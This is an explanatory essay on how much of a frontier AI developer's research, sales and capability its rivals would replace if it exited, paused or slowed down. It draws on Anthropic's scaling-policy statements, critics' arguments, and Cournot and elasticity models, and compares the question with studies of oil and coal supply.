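# How far other AI developers would make up for one that stops or slows down

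## What it means for other developers to replace one that stops

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of the people who run these companies believe their work could end very badly, and they have to decide whether to carry on. If one company stops, its rivals may do some or all of the work it would have done. Similarly, when a farm leaves a market or a worker leaves a trade, economists ask how far the total falls once everyone else has adjusted.

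Developers have publicly discussed whether they would stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the same passage he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not get there first. These statements are consistent only if other developers would not fully make up for Anthropic's stopping, or if Anthropic would refuse to contribute to the harm regardless of what others did. Some companies' safety policies also provide for a possible halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve such policies, credited OpenAI with a commitment to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds, but found that most lacked a clear and binding promise.

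The usual reason for not stopping alone is that rivals would carry on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race in which companies want to slow down, or say they do, but cannot because the others would overtake them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a company pausing alone might sacrifice years of effort and drop out of the leading group, and still leave the world "no safer". Anthropic, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), says that a lone pause would change who the front-runner is. "No safer" is a strong claim, because it requires the other developers to replace nearly all the work the company stopped doing, or to replace less of it but work more carelessly.

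### The replacement rate

Call the effort or output that a company withdraws W. The replacement rate, R, is the share of W that other developers add within a stated time because of the withdrawal. The net effect is then:

net reduction = W × (1 − R)

In a hypothetical market, four developers, A, B, C and D, have equal shares. Each has 100 units of research compute, meaning the chips and power it uses to build better models. D stops, so W is 100.

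| Replacement rate | A, B and C together add | Total research compute | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | −20 | 280 | 120 |
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 360 | 40 |
| 100% | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 120% | 120 | 420 | −20 |

If the replacement rate is negative, the other developers slow down too, perhaps because they no longer face competition from D. If the rate is above 100%, they add more than D took away, so the total ends up higher than before. Full replacement would require a large increase from the three other companies, because each would have to add 33 units, a third of what it already has.

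The words "because of the withdrawal" matter because this industry grows so fast. Suppose all four developers have 400 units of research compute between them, and each plans to double its share within a year. D stops, and a year later A, B and C have 600 units between them. With D the total would have been 800, so D withdrew 200 units, and the others replaced none of them because they only did what they had already planned. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that they had more than made up for D, since the total rose from 400 to 600.

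The basic economic model of a labour market gives no reason to start by assuming 100% replacement. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for people choosing careers, considers what happens when one more person joins a field. In a competitive labour market, the number of jobs rises by between zero and one, and by one half if supply and demand have equal slopes. By the same reasoning, one person leaving reduces the number of jobs by between zero and one, so the replacement rate falls between 0% and 100%, depending on how strongly workers and employers respond to wages. Rates below 0% or above 100% cannot arise in this model; they require rivals who respond to one another as well as to prices.

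The number of places for trainee doctors in Britain is more or less fixed, so when one candidate declines a place, another takes it, and the replacement rate is about 100%. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the opposite case of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find. Turning down a job there doesn't open a place for someone else, so the rate is about zero. Frontier developers resemble both cases. A company that already buys every chip and hires every able researcher it can find can't expand just because D stops, but it will buy D's chips and hire D's researchers if they become available.

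### Chips, sales and the highest capability

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls this the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Further training then improves the model at particular kinds of task. For both stages, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out what is worth doing at full scale. Training, experiments and running the finished model for customers all take compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as specialised chips, data centres and power.

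Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives a rough idea of how the company divides its compute between serving customers and other uses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. The $5.93 billion includes the company's everyday use of its own models, so it is not all research compute. Anthropic manages all its compute as one shared pool, so a chip can be used to serve customers one month and run experiments the next.

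"Replacing D" can therefore refer to inputs (research compute and researchers), to the output that developers sell to customers, or to the highest capability that anyone has reached by a given date. The replacement rate can differ widely among these three. In an invented example, every developer's capability rises by one point a month, and D is three months ahead, at 103 points against 100 for each of its three rivals. D then stops permanently. The rivals quickly take over 60 of its 100 units of research compute, 20 each, which gives each rival a fifth more compute and makes it a tenth faster. All of D's customers find another supplier. Six months later, the results are as follows.

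| Measure | If D had continued | If D stops and nobody responds | If D stops and the others respond | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 400 | 300 | 360 | 60% |
| Sales to customers | 400 | 300 | 400 | 100% |
| Highest capability | 109 | 106 | 106.6 | 20% |

If D stopped, customers would notice no shortage, and an investor counting chips would see a moderate fall. D's exit would delay the first really dangerous model by most of D's lead over other developers.

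If D instead starts three months behind the others, at 97 points, and everything else stays the same, the highest capability after six months is 106 with or without D, as long as the other developers don't respond to its exit. D's exit alone doesn't lower the frontier, so there is no replacement rate to calculate. But if A, B and C pick up D's chips, they still reach 106.6. The frontier moves faster even though total research compute falls by 40 units, because the exit moves chips from a follower to the leaders. This assumes that the leaders were learning nothing from D's work. A company well behind the leaders that stops in order to slow the frontier could therefore speed it up.

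Replacing D's sales quickly can also slow the replacement of its research. Any developer that takes on D's customers needs chips to serve them, and Anthropic reports that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute it has. If many of D's customers move to a developer in that position, it must turn some away, buy more capacity or take compute from its own research.

The right measure of replacement depends on the danger. If a company fears what ordinary users might do with a capable model, what matters most is how many models are sold and how good they are. For a company that fears a system nobody can control, when anyone first builds one matters far more.

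Capability also differs from chips in that others can copy it. The first company to reach a level of capability pays for the failed attempts, and the next one starts out knowing that the level can be reached. Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, while training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Part of their explanation is that capability follows a power law, under which each step takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took, so a company content to stay one step behind avoids most of the cost.

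The gaps between AI developers are short. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months. In an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in showing that a delay would seriously harm his company, but the Epoch estimate also suggests that the gaps are short.

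If D is the leader, other developers will probably match within months whatever it has already shown to be possible, so D cannot withdraw those advances by stopping. Stopping would, however, withhold D's next step, including the demonstration that it works. Developers that had been following D's direction would then have to search for themselves, which lowers the replacement rate.

### Exit, pause and slowdown

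A developer that stops or slows down may intend to end frontier development for good (an exit), halt it temporarily while keeping its staff and chips (a pause), or continue with less effort (a slowdown). These differ in how much effort the developer withdraws, and even more in what it leaves for rivals to take.

When a developer stops, its researchers look for other jobs and its investors look for other companies, but what happens to its chips depends on its contracts. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier estimate of at least $518 billion, spread over a decade, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A company that stopped developing frontier models with such contracts in place would have a strong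 reason to sublet the capacity. Anthropic's largest deal for Nvidia chips is easier to leave. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The supplier, SpaceXAI, develops its own frontier models, so cancelling would return to a rival chips that rent for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with it.

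A developer that stops can deliberately pass its resources to a rival. In its founding charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the charter doesn't make clear which projects would qualify. If D left on those terms and handed A everything it had, the replacement rate for inputs would approach 100%.

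A pause leaves much less for competitors to take over. While D waits, its 100 units of research compute stand idle or run safety work, its researchers stay on the payroll, and A, B and C have to find any extra capacity elsewhere. They also know that D will return, which is a reason not to build for customers who may leave again. Meanwhile, the chips D ordered earlier keep arriving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this effect in a pause agreed between the United States and China. Compute keeps growing while capability stands still, so a party that breaks the pause needs less time to close the same gap. A company that resumes work openly gets the same benefit, so a six-month pause may set it back by less than six months.

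Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that paused its research for a year while rivals released new models would probably lose many of its customers in that time, even if it kept offering its existing models.

Real decisions blur these categories. In November 2026, Anthropic paused one activity but slowed down across its research as a whole. It put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that the company kept its technical staff and moved some of them to safety and security work. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It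 also says that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time.

In such a case, W is hard to determine. Suppose D uses 40 of its 100 units for pretraining, then halts it but moves 15 of those units to other work on capabilities. D has withdrawn 25 units, so an estimate that started from 100, or even 40, would overstate the effect even before accounting for rivals. Outsiders may also be unable to check the figure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The delay had therefore taken little from sales by then, whatever it had withdrawn from research.

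### How long the others have

A replacement rate needs a date, because different things limit rivals at different times.

For the first weeks and months, the other developers work with the chips and staff they already have. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents short-term compute at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds that capacity. If the other developers plan the same way, their quickest response is to reassign what they have, by moving chips from serving customers to research or dropping side projects.

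Over one to two years, A, B and C can hire D's researchers, take over its leases and bid for the capacity it had on order. Deliveries under contracts they had signed before D stopped do not count towards replacement, for the same reason that planned growth does not.

Beyond that, suppliers can build new chip factories and data centres. These need investment, and large sites may also need grid connections, network upgrades and extra generation, as IBTimes UK notes. More time does not guarantee a higher rate, however, because suppliers that have permanently lost D's chip orders might build less than they otherwise would have.

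An exit lasts through all these stages, but a six-week pause ends before rivals could hire many people or open a new data centre. For a pause that short, the relevant replacement rate is what rivals can achieve with their existing staff and data centres.

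## What developers, critics and forecasters say would happen

Many people have argued about whether a frontier developer should stop alone, but hardly any have said how much of its work others would replace, or by when. The most detailed case against stopping comes from Anthropic, which would lose a very large business if it stopped. Much of the opposing case comes from people who already want frontier developers to close.

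### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to halt training on any model whose abilities passed a set level, unless it was sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this pledge a binary trigger. Version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its competitors do, including safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that the company turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

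The April 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused to make its models safer while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

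In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to check that the others had. One developer could pause alone immediately, they write, but that "accomplishes much less".

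A lone pause that achieves "much less" than a coordinated one could still achieve a good deal. If D stops and its rivals replace 60% of its work, total research compute still falls by 40 units, though an agreement among all four developers would achieve far more. Favaro and Clark object specifically that a lone pause would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation they want. Neither point is an estimate of how much extra work the others would do. Commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further, saying that a single company's pause "would accomplish little". It cites Anthropic's own statement as support, so it is hardly an independent judgement.

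A lone stop would make the world less safe in the way Anthropic describes only if other developers carried on, took up a good part of the abandoned work, and were less careful than the one that stopped. Anthropic argues mainly that they would carry on and be less careful, but rivals that only carried on as planned would not replace any of the abandoned work.

How much replacement the argument needs depends on how careless the rivals are. Suppose that risk is proportional to research compute, and that a unit of compute carries more risk at A, B or C than at D. D's exit removes its own risk and adds the risk of whatever work the others take up, so total risk falls as long as the replacement rate stays below this break-even point:

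break-even replacement rate = D's risk per unit ÷ rivals' risk per unit

| Rivals' risk per unit, relative to D's | D's exit lowers total risk if the replacement rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

These break-even rates are lower if, as Anthropic argues, a developer's safety research and example also make its rivals safer. Suppose rivals are 1.5 times as risky as D, and losing D's research and example makes them another 5% riskier. The extra 5% applies to the 300 units the rivals already use as well as to anything they add, so the break-even rate falls from 67% to about 49%. Anthropic could therefore do harm by stopping alone, as it claims, even if its rivals replaced only half its work, but only if it is much more careful than they are and they learn from it.

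Critics of the new policy doubt that the difference in care would last. They point out that a company can become less cautious, and that a developer that moves as fast as its least careful rival is no longer the careful one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself, though he prefers an open change to a silent one. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that the company looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If the problems go well beyond those methods, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In that case, extra work at Anthropic would be about as dangerous as the same amount of work elsewhere, so stopping would reduce the risk at almost any replacement rate below 100%.

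### When Anthropic says it would wait

Anthropic does promise to delay in some circumstances, which show what it assumes about its rivals. It says it would delay development and deployment if it had built, or would soon build, what it calls a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

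This amounts to accepting that other developers can't easily replace a leader's work while its lead lasts, so holding back during that period gains real time. But the promise is weaker than it looks, because D requires clear evidence about models that rivals may not have released. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a promise applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

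Anthropic has a separate procedure for the opposite case, in which the industry's models already pose a high risk and the company wants to continue partly because others impose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to estimate what competitors would do if it stopped, so a report could meet every requirement by showing that rivals have similar models while Anthropic continues.

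Amodei's comments on Anthropic's delay in November 2026 also give no evidence that other developers replaced its work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. That may well be true of Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, but a developer that delays for six weeks falls six weeks further behind a rival even if the rival only does what it had always planned to do.

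All these speakers have something to gain from the answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, soon after reaching a valuation of $965 billion, had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before it published *When AI builds itself*. It also reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype. People with a stake in a company that size have a reason to believe that closing it would be futile. OpenAI argued that same week, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab". That argument is about who should decide, and does not show how much of a company's work OpenAI thinks rivals would replace.

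### Whether anyone else would take up the work

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's case is that very few organisations are seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One proponent, who said he held the view weakly, counted only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that their founders believed in the goal when most of the field thought it foolish and there was little money in it, while other companies use the phrase because it's fashionable and have no real plan for getting there. He thought that if all three stopped, the rest of the industry would go on making bigger language models (systems like ChatGPT that learn from text) and would reach general intelligence only by a roundabout route that might take a few decades longer.

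How far rivals would make up for D depends largely on whether progress needs rare vision or mostly resources. Favaro and Clark argue in *When AI builds itself* that it mostly needs resources. They write that ideas which change the whole approach arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Their evidence comes from Anthropic, where the company's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its products and systems. If they are right, a rival with enough chips can do most of what D would have done, even if it doesn't share the convictions of D's founders. But they allow that a great researcher's judgement may not come from more computing power, and that progress may need a new idea to continue.

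The claim that larger language models are mostly harmless has also become much harder to defend. It was based on the assumption that language models would not lead to general intelligence, so companies that only scaled them up would not build anything dangerous. If language models can already do much of the work of improving language models, a company can get close to general intelligence without a theory of it.

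More developers could also continue the work than the argument assumes. Fortune lists Google, xAI and Meta among the leading developers, and says most of those on its list are in a high-stakes race. It reported in June that three of the main developers were moving towards stock market listings. If D closed, its staff could start another company, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. Investors who had wanted to own part of D could back that company or one of the existing developers.

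Still, a long list of candidates doesn't establish a high replacement rate. Companies already working as fast as they can would need D's chips, staff, customers or money to do more, and a new company would have to assemble all of these before it added anything. The "few serious actors" argument is probably wrong that nobody would step in, but those who reply to it often assume that if someone would step in, they would do everything D would have done.

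A narrower version of the argument is that when a leading developer stops, the companies behind it lose an example to follow. This is most persuasive when one company is far ahead. When several are within months of one another, a close rival can demonstrate the next advance almost as soon as the developer that stopped would have, and the companies behind can follow that rival instead.

### Stopping as a political signal

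Other critics accept that rivals would carry on at first, but argue that governments would have to take the danger seriously if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it had concluded that its product might kill everyone. They also think other developers, several of which have said they would prefer to go more slowly if they could, would see that coordination was possible. Measures of chips or customers would not capture this effect, because it would come from a change in the rules for all developers.

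Even a small chance of such a change can substantially lower the expected replacement rate. Suppose that D's exit has a 10% chance of leading to a law that halves the combined research compute of A, B and C, from 300 units to 150. Otherwise, they replace 60 of D's 100 units. On average, the others then add 39 units (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 150), so the expected replacement rate is 39% rather than 60%. If the chance of a law were about 29%, the expected rate would be zero. The argument depends on this chance, which nobody has seriously estimated.

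Some supporters want Anthropic to pause rather than exit. It would stop work on capabilities for about three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other developers to join. These supporters don't expect rivals to gain much ground in so short a time. Their main precedent is Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to hold back the general release of Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Afterwards, the head of Germany's federal cyber-security office called for a German AI safety institute, which supporters had not thought likely.

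The model itself may have had more to do with this than Anthropic's restraint. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a programme to use it for defence, and that would have alarmed governments however Anthropic had released the model. A company that paused because it feared losing control of a future system would have no such concrete evidence to show them.

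Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped write version 3.0 of its policy, thinks a lone pause could backfire. Speaking for himself, he expects that in the current political climate it would make the company look deluded and alarmist, and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also argues that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone stop, so a company that falls behind loses influence over whether that happens. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions well enough to commit to them now. One reason is that a company may believe its systems are dangerous long before it can convince anybody else.

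In his prediction about fundraising and recruitment, Karnofsky at least explains how rivals might do more, which Anthropic's official documents mostly don't, but he gives no figures. His point about leadership is harder to assess, because a company could use it at every stage of the race to justify staying in for the next. Critics also object that he treats political will as something Anthropic can't influence, when its executives are among the people politicians listen to most on this subject.

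The effect of a signal depends on who sends it and what they lose by sending it. If a struggling developer closed and cited the danger to humanity, many people would take this as an excuse for a failing business. People can question a successful company's motives too. When Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers. Amodei described the delays that Anthropic had accepted as costly, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price can't show what a delay will cost, but the rise makes it easier to dismiss a short pause as good publicity. A permanent exit would be much harder to dismiss, because the shareholders would lose the business.

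A pause could also act as a signal to investors. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* is a work of fiction in which a pause wipes more than $800 billion off the value of AI-related companies in two days because investors wonder whether other developers will halt too. The figures are invented and are not evidence, but the mechanism is coherent. If investors became less willing to fund A, B and C, D's exit could slow them down without any new law. Karnofsky expects the reverse, that money would move to the rivals. The outcome would depend on whether investors took the pause as news about the whole technology or only about one company.

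### The few numbers anyone has offered

Published guesses about one developer's effect on the pace of AI are very rare and come from comments on internet forums. In 2023 one commenter said Anthropic had sped up AI by three to five months. Another guessed that AI would arrive five to ten years later if three laboratories all stopped. Neither commenter estimated how much of a developer's lost work others would make up.

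The guess of three to five months could imply a positive or a negative replacement rate, depending on how much progress would have been lost if nobody had responded. If D has been working for two years and contributed a quarter of the field's progress in that time, then without D, and with no response from the others, the field would be six months behind where it is now. If it would be only three to five months behind, the others would have replaced between 17% and 50% of D's contribution. But if D contributed only a tenth of the progress, the field would be just 2.4 months behind with no response. A loss of three to five months would then mean that D had also sped up its rivals, and the replacement rate would be negative.

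Closing an AI company today could slow AI development much less than opening it sped that development up. The company has published results, trained staff and given its rivals someone to race against. If it closes, its results will remain public and other developers can hire its staff.

Dividing the other guess by three doesn't give the effect of one laboratory stopping either. If only D stops, A, B and C can fully replace its research compute by each adding a third to their own. If A, B and C all stop, D would have to quadruple its research compute to replace theirs. Each time another developer stops, fewer remain to make up for a larger loss, so three laboratories stopping together could cause a long delay even if any one of them stopping alone would cause hardly any.

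A further objection to estimates based on product releases is that a developer may cause a product to appear four months early without bringing transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) four months closer. If the later stages have to wait for power stations and chip factories, an early chatbot may make almost no difference to when transformative AI arrives. But it could bring that date forward by more than four months if it persuades investors to start building those factories a year sooner. Anyone who has measured the effect on release dates still has to judge which of these is closer to the truth.

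No survey or forecast published in 2025 or 2026 appears to address directly how much of one frontier developer's work the others would replace. A useful question would specify the company, whether it exits or only pauses, and why. Forecasters would then estimate total research compute, or the highest capability, on a fixed date with and without the stop. The reason for stopping matters because forecasters asked only what will happen "if Anthropic stops" will imagine circumstances in which it would, such as a serious accident or alarming test results. Those circumstances would slow the other developers too, so forecasters would overestimate the effect of the stop itself.

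## What market models predict

Economists can calculate a replacement rate without forecasts, using how much more rivals produce and how much less buyers buy when the price rises. They often do this for oil and coal, because governments considering closing a mine or an oil field are also told that someone else will supply the same fuel. The calculation suits goods such as barrels of oil, which frontier AI research only partly resembles.

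### Suppliers who take the price as given

In the simplest model, each supplier assumes it can't influence the market price. If supplier D stops selling, buyers want more at the old price than the remaining suppliers, A, B and C, produce, so the price rises. The higher price leads A, B and C to produce more and some buyers to buy less. The price stops rising once the extra output and the reduction in purchases together equal what D used to sell.

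The supply elasticity is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Suppose D withdraws a small amount, equal to 1% of the market, and the price rises by x%. If D's rivals have a share s of the market, they add s × supply elasticity × x. Buyers give up demand elasticity × x. These two amounts must add up to the 1% that D withdrew, and the replacement rate is the rivals' part of the total:

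replacement rate = (s × supply elasticity) ÷ (s × supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In the running example, s is 0.75. If the demand elasticity is 1, a supply elasticity of 0.5 gives 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%, and a supply elasticity of 3 gives 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%. These elasticities are illustrative, not measurements of the AI industry.

D's withdrawal removes a quarter of the market, which is large enough that it is better to solve for the new price exactly. Suppose both elasticities stay constant, and p is the new price divided by the old one. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the rivals make 300 × p^0.5 units and buyers want 400 ÷ p. These amounts are equal when the price has risen by 21%. The rivals then make 330 units, replacing 30% of D's output. With a supply elasticity of 3, the price rises by only 7% and the rivals replace 72%. These exact answers are slightly higher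 than estimates that assume a small withdrawal, because the rivals' share grows from 75% to 100% as D winds down, so more of the market can respond to each further unit that D withdraws.

The demand elasticity matters as much as the supply elasticity. The exact results for D's exit are:

| Demand elasticity | Replacement rate if supply elasticity is 0.5 | Replacement rate if supply elasticity is 3 |
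|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 90% |
| 1 | 30% | 72% |
| 2 | 18% | 57% |

### Four companies that can move the price

Each of four large companies would know that selling more lowers the price of everything it sells. In a model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each company takes this into account when choosing how much to make.

Suppose the price is 600 minus total output, and each unit costs 100 to make. A company that makes q units then earns q × (500 − q − the others' output), which is highest when q = (500 − the others' output) / 2. With four companies, A, B, C and D, each makes (500 − 300) / 2 = 100 units. If D stops, the other three each make (500 − 250) / 2 = 125. Total output falls from 400 to 375, so A, B and C replace 75% of what D made.

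If B and C had kept their output the same, A would have added 50 units. But B and C expand too, which lowers the price A can expect, so each of the three adds only 25.

The same steps work for any number of equal companies, n. Each makes 1/(n + 1) of the 500 units that buyers would take if the price only covered the cost. After one leaves, each of the others makes 1/n of the 500, an increase of 1/(n(n + 1)). Multiplying that increase by the n − 1 companies that remain, and dividing by what the leaver made, gives:

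replacement rate = (n − 1) ÷ n

The Cournot replacement rate is 50% with two companies, 75% with four and 90% with ten, so a company achieves less by leaving a crowded market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured concentration in the market for running AI models with a standard index that adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Those figures match a market of about 2.2 equal companies at the start and 4.8 at the end, which would raise the replacement rate from 54% to 79%. These rates are for sales, though, and the calculation assumes equal companies, while those that sell AI models differ greatly in size.

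The 75% for four companies also depends on a straight-line demand curve. If the demand elasticity is 1 at every price, the same model gives 56%. In both versions, each rival can produce more at the same cost per unit, which a company with full data centres cannot do.

### Full data centres and D's chips

Capacity limits change the result sharply. The table uses the straight-line version of the model, in which each company made 100 units before D stopped.

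| After D stops | A makes | B makes | C makes | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can expand freely | 125 | 125 | 125 | 75% |
| Each can make at most 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 30% |
| A and B are full, C can expand freely | 100 | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| All three are full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| All three are full but share 60 units of D's capacity | 120 | 120 | 120 | 60% |

A single rival with spare capacity can replace half of D's output even when the other two have none. So if one developer has plenty of chips, evidence that most others are short of them doesn't show that the replacement rate is low.

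If the rivals took over all of D's capacity, each could make 133 units but would make only 125, because making more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. Developers racing to build the most capable model probably wouldn't leave chips idle for that reason, so the replacement rate for research compute could approach 100%.

In the price-taking model, too, rivals replace much more of D's output if they take over its chips. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, they replace 30% if D's chips lie idle, and 73% if they take over 60 of D's 100 units and use them as they use their own.

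D also buys chips, so when it leaves the market, the price of chips falls. A, B and C then buy more chips, and chip makers produce fewer. The replacement rate for research compute is the share of D's former purchases that its rivals take up. A high supply elasticity now lowers this rate, because chip makers cut production when they lose orders. The table compares this case with the earlier one, using a demand elasticity of 1 throughout and assuming that the four developers are the only buyers.

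| Supply elasticity | D's chips lie idle and rivals must expand without them | D stops buying chips and rivals can buy them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 63% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% |

The middle column uses the rivals' supply elasticity, and the right-hand column uses the chip makers'. With a fixed number of chips, the replacement rate can therefore be 0% or 100%, so anyone who argues that a chip shortage implies a low replacement rate has to explain what happens to D's chips.

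### What studies of oil and coal found

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) used the elasticity formula to estimate how much of a closed oil field's output other producers would replace. It collected 21 estimates of the demand elasticity for crude oil, which averaged 0.33, and nine of the supply elasticity, which averaged 0.42. The supply elasticity is an average over all producers, counting those that cannot respond as zero, so it replaces s × supply elasticity in the formula. This gives a replacement rate of 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. Drawing 10,000 pairs of elasticities at random from the same studies gave an average rate of 57%.

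Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated a similar figure for a ban on new and renewed leases for extracting fossil fuels from American public lands and waters. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Opening public lands and waters to fossil fuel extraction* (2018) reports their finding that each barrel left undeveloped lowers world oil consumption by about half a barrel.

Erickson and Lazarus, like Prest and colleagues, estimated the replacement from models of the oil market rather than observing it. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer abroad pumps half a barrel more, nobody can trace the increase to the closure, as Prest and colleagues acknowledge. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than two separate measurements would be, but it does suggest that ordinary assumptions about oil lead to a replacement rate of around half.

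Official assessments in the United States have come to very different conclusions. The Interior Department approved large extraction projects after its model predicted that they would hardly change total emissions, or would even reduce them. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) explains that in one case the department had assumed that foreign consumption would stay the same when world supply fell. A federal appeals court faulted this assumption. In the formula, if buyers responsible for 80% of oil consumption never respond to the price, the average demand elasticity falls from 0.33 to about 0.07, and the replacement rate rises from 56% to about 86%, even with no change in how rivals' supply responds.

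The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a replacement. In *Federal Coal Program Reform, the Clean Power Plan*, Gerarden, Reeder and Stock (2020) simulated the American power industry with an extra charge on coal mined on federal land, which supplies about 40% of the country's coal. With a charge of about $20 a ton in 2030 and no other new climate rules, other mines replaced 0.47 tons of each ton of federal coal lost. At about $101 a ton, they replaced only 0.01 tons. The larger charge sent more buyers to the other mines, which raised the price of their coal until power companies switched to gas, which these figures don't count.

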